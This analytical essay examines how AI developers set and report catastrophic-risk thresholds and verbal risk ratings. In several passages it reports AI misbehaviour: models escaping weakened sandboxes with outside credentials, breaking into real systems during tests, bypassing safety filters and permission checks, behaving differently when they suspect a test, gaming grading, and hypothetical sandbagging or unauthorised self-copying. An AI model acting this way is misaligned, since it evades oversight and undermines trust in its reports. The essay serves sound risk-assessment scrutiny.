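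The usual reply is that a developer can test capabilities before release but cannot measure the other quantities. The Frontier Model Forum grants that a threshold of this kind measures risk directly, but considers it difficult to implement reliably because estimates of future risk are complex and uncertain. A developer can run a cyber test the week before a launch, and others can repeat it, but nobody can count next year's attackers. A company required to keep risk below one in ten thousand would have to guess *N*, and a guess ten times too low would make its risk estimate ten times too low. Staff under pressure to release a model could also sincerely settle on a guess that permits the release.

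Tiers also serve a more modest purpose than informing the public about risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds as points that trigger closer scrutiny or extra safeguards. Thresholds can serve this purpose well without an estimate of how likely harm is.

This is a good argument for basing triggers on capabilities, but a weaker one for giving no risk estimate, because setting tiers also requires guesses about risk. Someone had to decide which scenarios were serious enough for a tier, that helping experts with new pathogens belongs above helping novices with old ones, and what Google DeepMind means by "severe". If developers published a rough risk range next to each tier and stated their assumptions, outsiders could challenge these judgements.

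The reply is also strongest for the first model to reach a tier, when nobody has any experience of how people will use it. For later models, developers can look at what people did with the earlier ones. When Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse models at the same level and how severe the results were. It expects to rely on experts' estimates for other parameters. So the company plans to use some of the quantities its critics want, but after it has assigned the tier.

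Such evidence is easiest to get for cyber, because attacks are common and leave records. Anthropic analysed how malicious users employ AI and found that they now use it in later, more complex stages of their operations, and that attacks are becoming more autonomous. The analysis leaves out attempts that Anthropic didn't detect, but it is a starting point for estimating *N*. Biological attacks are so rare that no comparable record exists, so an estimate for them would have to rely mainly on expert opinion.

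Anthropic also concluded from the same data that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers have become less effective. This is a problem for the tiers, since OpenAI's second cyber tier refers to small organisations and Meta's scenarios separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones. If a model can supply the skill, an attacking group's size or training is a poorer guide to the damage it can do.

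## Numbers that are not probabilities of harm

The frameworks describe capability tiers mostly in words, but they also contain a few numbers, some of which could easily be mistaken for estimates of risk. For example, a limit of "1 out of 20" is the largest share of forbidden questions that a model may answer in a test. Other figures give the size of a disaster or the speed of AI research.

The table lists the main figures in four documents from three companies: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for the two regimes; OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025); the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); and the framework that xAI (2025) used until June 2026. California's legislature chose the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and the companies chose the rest.

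| Figure | Document | What it counts | Sample or baseline | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Harm from one incident | None | Follows SB 53 |
| Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deaths and grave injuries, or economic damage | None | Keeps attention on the gravest risks |
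| 5 times faster | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Time to produce a new model generation | OpenAI's pace in 2024 | None for the number 5 |
| 2 times faster | Anthropic's policy | Progress in overall AI capabilities | The expected pace and the fastest past pace without much AI help | None for the number 2 |
| Within a factor of 5 | Anthropic's policy | Cost of replacing researchers with models | Anthropic's research staff | None for the number 5 |
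| Under 1 in 20 | xAI's former framework | Restricted questions that the model answers | An internal test of unstated size | None |
| Under 1 in 2 | xAI's former framework | Dishonest answers under pressure | A public benchmark, MASK | None |

### The size of a harm

A risk estimate needs both a probability and a severity, and OpenAI gives numbers for severity. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its version.

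OpenAI sets a far higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework, where a harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people would fall well below this threshold, even though it would far exceed the one in OpenAI's other document. OpenAI says it chose the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

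Anthropic gives no casualty figure in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats, and leaves statutory definitions to its separate compliance documents. The policy's closest indication of scale is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

All of these figures are minimum thresholds for deciding which disasters belong in an assessment. A scenario with 60 deaths and one with 6 million both meet SB 53's threshold.

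### Test scores without published cut-offs

Developers also use scored tests to measure what a model can do. OpenAI sets certain scores in advance for its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds". It runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the scores are relevant to inherent risk.

If no test reaches its threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its leaders, may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. But OpenAI doesn't give the threshold values where it describes the tests in its framework, so an outsider can't tell whether a given test's threshold is 40% or 90%.

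xAI's 2025 framework named tests but set no cut-offs for them. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions from dozens of virologists on practical laboratory skills; BioLP-bench, where a model has to find a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol; and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. A score of 70% on the virology test would be the share of questions a model answered correctly, not the probability of anything happening outside the test.

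In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. In its changelog, Anthropic argues that predefined tests may miss emerging risks, or may be overly cautious compared with the ability that causes concern. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. At the same time, Anthropic dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold buffer before a threshold, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size.

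### Speed-ups of AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry that models will speed up AI research, because dangerous abilities could then appear faster than people can find and manage them. Both companies put a number on the speed-up.

OpenAI would rate a model "Critical" for self-improvement if the model led to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if OpenAI could sustain this pace for several months. Its example is an improvement like the step from its model o1 to o3, completed in four weeks, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. A model would also be rated Critical if it acted as a superhuman research scientist, but OpenAI doesn't quantify this. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

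OpenAI says a large speed-up would be dangerous because its oversight might no longer be able to identify and manage new risks in time, but it doesn't explain why it set the threshold at five times rather than three or ten. That figure may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to a critical cyber threshold.

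Anthropic considers its threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate has a larger effect than it may seem, because progress compounds. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and makes algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, and

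9 × 9 = 81,

so the yearly gain rises from 9 times to 81 times, not to 18. At five times the pace, the gain on the same assumptions would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. OpenAI measures time per model generation and not this combined gain, so the two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI's appears to be much harder to reach.

Anthropic also considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, "within a factor of 5". This 5 is a ratio of costs, unlike OpenAI's 5, which is a ratio of speeds. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that did all their work for $4 billion a year would presumably qualify.

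Anthropic has had to reword the doubling several times. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. According to Anthropic (2026), this could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April it clarified that it meant progress in overall capabilities. Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce twice the progress, since they may run short of computing power or good ideas.

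In July, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools kept it at that usual pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

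*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three similar complaints about OpenAI's version. First, OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", so nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the line. Second, OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed it, and self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. Third, the post argues that the line comes too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is right if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace is equivalent to 35 months. OpenAI could still act sooner if it recognised that it had a superhuman research scientist, but this test is just as vague.

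The post proposes that OpenAI halt when its models reach a two-month "time horizon" as measured by METR, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Outsiders could check this much more easily than a speed-up inside OpenAI. But it measures what a model can do, not how fast research is going, and someone would still have to justify choosing two months rather than one or six.

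### xAI's limits on forbidden answers and dishonesty

The other kind of number is a maximum rate of bad behaviour. xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, set two such limits but has since dropped both.

Under its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" and gave dishonest responses in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK benchmark. xAI described both limits as criteria for accepting risk and planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Instead, xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June with one that contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. It now commits to releasing a model only if the risks are "acceptable", but gives no figure. The limits were still in force when xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, but not when it released Grok 4.6 in August, a date reported in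 SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

The restricted queries concerned biology and chemistry. xAI wrote them with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for an internal test that also contained harmless questions. It didn't say how many restricted queries there were. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, notes that xAI also didn't specify whether the rate applied with or without jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. This makes a large difference because somebody who wants a weapon will presumably try jailbreaks.

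The number of queries also affects how precise the measured rate is. Suppose the test had 100 restricted queries and the model answered 4 of them. Its true rate on such queries could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the model might pass a 5% limit by luck. If it answered 80 out of 2,000, also 4%, the plausible range would be only about 3% to 5%.

xAI's model cards may not supply the missing details, because they can use a different test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a "response rate" on thousands of queries about all kinds of serious crime, with separate results for two types of jailbreak. Some of these queries are translations of others, so the number of distinct questions is smaller. The overall rate could be low even if the rate on biology queries were high.

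MASK instead compares what a model says in response to a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* reports tests of 30 widely used models and the public release of 1,000 scenarios. The paper expresses confidence that larger models are no more honest than smaller ones, so a developer can't rely on scale to reduce the rate of lying.

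xAI gave no reason for either figure. One in two seems very lenient for honesty, since a model could pass while lying in 49% of the cases. But it's hard to say what the right figure would be, because nobody knows how much a given rate of lying on MASK adds to the risk of losing control of a model. An answer rate is easier to connect to harm, and doing so shows how little the figure of 1 in 20 settles by itself.

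### From an answer rate to a chance of harm

Three quantities determine how many harmful events to expect in a year: how many people attempt one with the model's help, the share of attempts in which the model answers, and the share of answered attempts that succeed. Multiplying them gives the expected number of events, *λ*:

*λ* = attempts × share answered × share of answered attempts that succeed.

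The chance of at least one event in the year is then

1 − e^(−*λ*),

where e is about 2.718. The second step is necessary because an expected number isn't a probability. If *λ* is 2, the chance can't be 200%; some years will have four events and others none. When events occur independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is e^(−*λ*), and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of one or more.

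The table keeps the answer rate at 5%, roughly xAI's old limit. All the inputs are invented.

| Attempts a year | Share answered | Answered attempts that succeed | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1 in 50 | 2 | 86% |

Depending on the assumptions, the same answer rate is compatible with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack each year or with near certainty. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, a developer could allow an answer rate of about 1 in 2 on the assumptions in the top row, 1 in 200 in the middle row, and 1 in 4,000 in the bottom row. xAI didn't publish this kind of argument, which could justify a cut-off.

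Putting a test result into the formula also requires care, because the test measures a rate per question and the formula uses a rate per attempt. An attacker whose question fails can reword it. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 20 wordings give a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if an attacker needs answers to ten different questions and asks each only once, with the same independent 5% chance, the chance of getting all ten is less than one in a trillion. A 5% rate in the test could therefore mean that nearly all serious attempts succeed or that almost none do.

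Events may also not be independent. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works reliably, many attackers will get past the safeguards in the same few weeks. For the same average, there would be more years with no attacks than the formula implies, but more attacks in the years that have any. The formula also counts attackers who would have succeeded without the model, so it overstates the risk the model adds.

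### The case for and against cut-offs

The best argument for numeric cut-offs is that outsiders can check them. Anyone with access to a model can run the public MASK scenarios and compare the result with the limit. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it said the MASK results were not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit contained no exception for coding models. If xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty, outsiders would have had no specific limit to check its explanation against.

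SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so xAI arguably had a legal duty to keep to its own limits from 1 January 2026 until it replaced the framework. The strength of that duty is less clear, because xAI said it "may utilize" its thresholds.

Numbers also help a company notice its own lapses. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that neither lapse made its models much less safe. It then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing, and removed the fixed buffer. These changes may well have been sensible, but they also show that precise rules are uncomfortable to keep and that companies can rewrite their own rules.

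The main argument against cut-offs is that they reward performance on the chosen test. A developer that has to stay under 1 in 20 will work on the questions in the test, or on similar ones. In xAI's case, SecureBio helped write the test and identify the narrow topics that xAI's filters block. There are good reasons to use the same experts for both, but a low answer rate may then show mainly that the filters block the topics xAI built them to block. An attacker could ask about something that neither the filters nor the test covers.

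A model could also pass xAI's biology test more easily by refusing every question about biology, which would give it an answer rate of zero but make it useless to biologists. The test included harmless questions, which would reveal this, but xAI set no limit on refusing them. xAI also tells its models in their standing instructions not to deceive the user. This could improve their scores on MASK, the honesty test, without much effect on how they behave under other instructions. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, as xAI acknowledged.

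*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that both limits are nearly meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. That seems right about meeting them, but failing to meet them is more informative. A model that answers a third of the restricted questions in a test has weak safeguards, however many attackers there are. Such limits can therefore be useful as minimum standards, even though they are poor measures of risk.

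Public tests are easy to check but also easy to train for. xAI kept its biology questions private, which made them harder to game from outside, but only xAI could say how a model had done on them. A private test run by somebody other than the developer would partly solve both problems. The EU AI Office has had the power to run its own evaluations since August 2026, but it would still have to decide what score was good enough, which would require its own estimate of how many people will attempt an attack.

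## Risk ratings given in words in reports on particular models

A framework describes how a developer will judge its models, and when a particular model comes out, the developer has to publish its judgement of that model, almost always in words. Anthropic calls a risk "low" or "very low". OpenAI reports that a model has reached a capability tier, or that it will treat the model as if it had. These are different claims, although they can look alike in a summary. Two readers may also take the same phrase to mean very different things.

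### System cards and Risk Reports

With each release, Anthropic publishes a system card, the kind of document in which SB 53 allows a developer to include its risk summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, and about 30 of them compare the model with the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk. The rest covers subjects such as cyber skills, honesty and performance at ordinary work. (Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms. Fable is for everyone and has strict filters, while Mythos is the same model with looser filters for vetted users.)

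Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Each report covers all of the company's public models, as well as internal ones that add significant risk, and explains how their abilities and the safeguards fit together. Each system card then states whether the new model changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report. Readers who want to know why Mythos 5.1 was rated "low" therefore also have to consult the August 2026 Risk Report, which has 186 pages according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

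Anthropic names its Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than the system card or the Risk Report, as its main compliance document for both SB 53 and the EU Code. When it announced the framework, Anthropic described system cards as one of the practices that the law would make mandatory, so the system card is probably the transparency report. The Risk Report may meet some legal requirements, but Anthropic doesn't design it to meet all of them.

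This matters because the Risk Reports, like the policy behind them, reserve "catastrophic risk" for far larger disasters than SB 53 does. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not in a Risk Report. The system card carries over the rating for the larger kind of disaster, and that risk can be very low while the risk of the smaller kind is considerably higher.

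The categories differ too. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. It doesn't rate cyberattacks by criminals, although SB 53 covers them. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released and describes the model's filters, but doesn't call the resulting risk low, moderate or high.

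### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic tried out its wording for risk levels in a practice report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) The rating covered the models Anthropic had available in summer 2025. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

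The February 2026 report uses nearly the same words. Anthropic believed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "very low but not negligible". The sentence doesn't specify a period, so the risk could be per year, over the model's working life, or until the next report.

Anthropic applies the rating "very low but not negligible" to both marginal risk and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. If there were five such developers, for example, the absolute risk would be about five times the marginal risk, and the rating would have to cover at least that range.

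In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview again rated the risk very low, but judged it higher than for earlier models.

In June, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low". Sixteen days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. The error was presumably a slip, and the company recorded the correction. But "low" is plausible in place of "very low", so the error probably took longer to notice than a percentage that was ten times too high would have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from 24 July, referred back to the "very low" rating and reported no new concerning properties.

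Anthropic then raised the rating to "low" in the August Risk Report, which covers its models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests in which they were told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The company disclosed three on 30 July and found the fourth in August while gathering records to share with METR. That incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated the model's risk "very low but not negligible" in February.

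The reason Anthropic gives for the change is "increased uncertainty", which is a different thing from evidence that the models are more dangerous. Still, uncertainty can properly raise a risk estimate. Suppose an analyst is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. After a surprise, she thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% are equally plausible. Her average is now

(0.01% + 0.1% + 2%) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.7%,

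or seven times as high, even though her middle estimate is the same. A move from "very low" to "low" might reflect reasoning like this, or it might mean only that the company is less sure of an unchanged estimate.

Other ratings also went up, as a comparison of the February report with the September card for Mythos 5.1 shows:

| Risk | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low rather than very low" |
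| Automated research and development | "Very low" | "Low" |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low, but still not negligible" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Model does not cross the capability threshold |

In the last row, a finding about ability replaces a risk rating, so readers can't tell from the two entries whether the risk went up or down.

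For automated research, Anthropic had less confidence in the August rating than in earlier ones because models had become too capable for its most concrete tests and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up. ai.rud.is reports that the rating stayed at "low", but the February table has "very low". The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic also wrote in February that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", using "low" to mean "low" or below.

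Anthropic downgraded its February rating for known weapons because it discovered a failure in its safeguards. Its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### How evidence becomes a rating

In the February report, Anthropic argues at length for its sabotage rating. It defines a grave case of sabotage as one that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help bring about a catastrophe, such as inserting security holes in the company's code or poisoning its successors' training data. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest steps would be. It then lists the factors that make the pathway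 unlikely and grades each as strong, moderate or weak.

One pathway is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly bad work on safety research, for instance by writing buggy code. Each act would be easy, but the model would have to do it very often to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic considers the model's apparent lack of inclination to do this a strong reason for reassurance, and monitoring a weak one, because a model might sandbag without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning. It also thinks selective sandbagging would be unlikely to make a given experiment take more than four times as long, since people still take part in all the critical work.

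For another pathway, in which copies of the model keep running inside Anthropic without permission, the summary table lists only a moderate factor (lack of inclination) and a weak one (monitoring), yet the overall rating is "very low but not negligible". This rating may be right, because the pathway would also require difficult actions that the model probably couldn't carry out undetected. But Anthropic gives no rule for combining the grades, so an outsider who agreed with every grade could still rate the overall risk "low" or "moderate".

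Anthropic says its argument depends on its expectations before training, its findings on the model's behaviour, its findings on the model's abilities, and its safeguards, and that a substantial change in any of these could increase the risk substantially. It also admits that its automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use and that it hadn't tested the monitoring from end to end.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presented the argument about misalignment more formally, as a set of numbered claims. These include that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The other parts of the report are less formal, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

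Some of these claims rest on weaker ones. Four lines of evidence support "very unlikely", and Anthropic rates two of them as making the misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger rating than any one of them alone, depending on how strong each is and how much they overlap. For example, if experience with earlier models and direct tests of the new one could each have revealed a problem, and neither did, that is more reassuring than either alone. But if the same blind spot affected both, the second would add little.

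METR externally reviewed some of this work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for the February report's section on automated research, METR had a version with five passages that the public can't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its review of the August rating for misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments. Such a review can find gaps in the argument but not an incident that the company itself has missed, as happened in February.

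### A sandbox test and the rating of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with this rating but describes the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes".

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, the new model was less likely to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. When Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking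 behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" in June and, after the incidents, as "low" in August. It also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low", although the rate had fallen to less than a twelfth of its earlier level. That is a higher risk rating than Mythos 5 received in June.

The rating can reasonably stay the same because the sandbox test mostly concerns misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about and can see. Anthropic's overall rating also depends on whether a model might have dangerous aims that nobody has discovered, and whether monitoring would stop it from acting on them. A model that rarely leaves a sandbox could still be dangerous if it left only when it could do so unnoticed. But the example shows how broad "low" is, since the rating can stay the same despite a large improvement on one relevant measure.

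The 3.1% is also not the chance that the model will break out of a sandbox in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenarios to give the model an opportunity that most real tasks don't. When Anthropic monitored the earlier Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, 10 million completions (an invented figure) could still include up to 1,000 such cases. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no aims of its own. How dangerous a rate is depends on what a model does in the bad cases, which neither percentage measures.

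Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

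The audit and the sandbox test are separate, so nobody can simply correct one figure with the other. But a worst case gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. Its rate in the remaining 57% would then be

3.1% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 5.4%,

which is still far below 39%. If it had recognised 90% of the scenarios, the same calculation would give 31%, and most of the apparent improvement over Mythos 5 could be an illusion. The rate is good evidence of progress only if the model seldom recognises the test or doesn't change its behaviour when it does.

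### A threshold reached, a threshold not ruled out, and a low risk

Developers make at least three kinds of claim in these reports, and any one of them can be true without the others. "The model has reached the threshold" is about what a model can do. "We can't rule out that it has" is about the developer's evidence. "The risk is low" is about what will happen in the world, usually with safeguards in place.

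In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic varies how it describes the model against CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. In the executive summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the fuller findings, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has conservatively treated earlier, weaker models as if they did. After the automated tests, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. It considers the risk low, though not negligible, because of its filters and other protections.

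Anthropic hesitated because the test results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. But in a test of designing DNA fragments that get past DNA manufacturers' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic decided to act as though it had established the ability, and someone who read only the summary would think it actually had.

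OpenAI openly assigns some risk ratings as a precaution. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In early 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases the High rating led to stronger safeguards, as intended. A series of such ratings may show only that the tests have become too easy to rule out High capability.

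Developers don't always assume the worst when a result is uncertain. In an evaluation of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people instead of real ones. Those criticisms are fair, but for known biological weapons, Anthropic resolved similar doubts by treating the model as over the threshold. The difference may be justified because biological weapons can kill far more people. Even so, readers have to check how the developer handles uncertainty for each risk.

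Risk can change while the capability finding stays the same. During the eleven months without filters, the models' capabilities and tier did not change, but the risk was higher than Anthropic had thought because the protections were missing for one group of users.

A rating of "not reached" can also hide how close a model is to a threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, part of which is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz objects that METR had just estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. METR's estimates may not measure the same quantity as the threshold. If they do, the model could be 5% short of the threshold or well past it, and "not reached" is a poor summary of the evidence either way.

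METR's own statement about the model was more guarded. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR based this judgement on access to the model and some information from Anthropic as of 23 September, before it had finished its study of the acceleration. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Full automation is only one of two ways to meet the threshold, so METR's judgement doesn't settle whether the model meets it. When METR tested Mythos 5.1, it said it wasn't checking whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

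Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers solved in the past. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Readers can use figures like these to see how far the models are from the threshold and judge how fast the gap is shrinking. For new biological weapons, by contrast, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic reports rising scores without specifying what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

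Some statements from Google and xAI describe how a model behaved and leave the reader to decide what that implies about risk. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reports that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. xAI's model card for Grok 4 reports how often the model answered forbidden questions.

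### How people interpret probability words

Intelligence agencies have had a similar problem for decades. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

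Experiments have found the same variation among ordinary readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. People's answers differed widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up its official definitions. The answers came closer to the official ranges when the sentence itself included the numbers. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found much the same pattern in 24 countries.

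People also assign a higher probability to a phrase when the event it describes is common (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986). Someone who considers AI catastrophes far-fetched may therefore interpret "unlikely" as one in a million, while a worried reader interprets it as one in five, and both would think that Anthropic agreed with them.

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies responded by publishing scales that tie words to numbers. The two scales don't match:

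| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

American intelligence analysts and the IPCC's climate scientists use some of the same words for different probabilities. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale and "unlikely" on the IPCC's. A 3% chance is "remote" on the intelligence scale and "very unlikely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", whereas the American ranges meet only at their edges.

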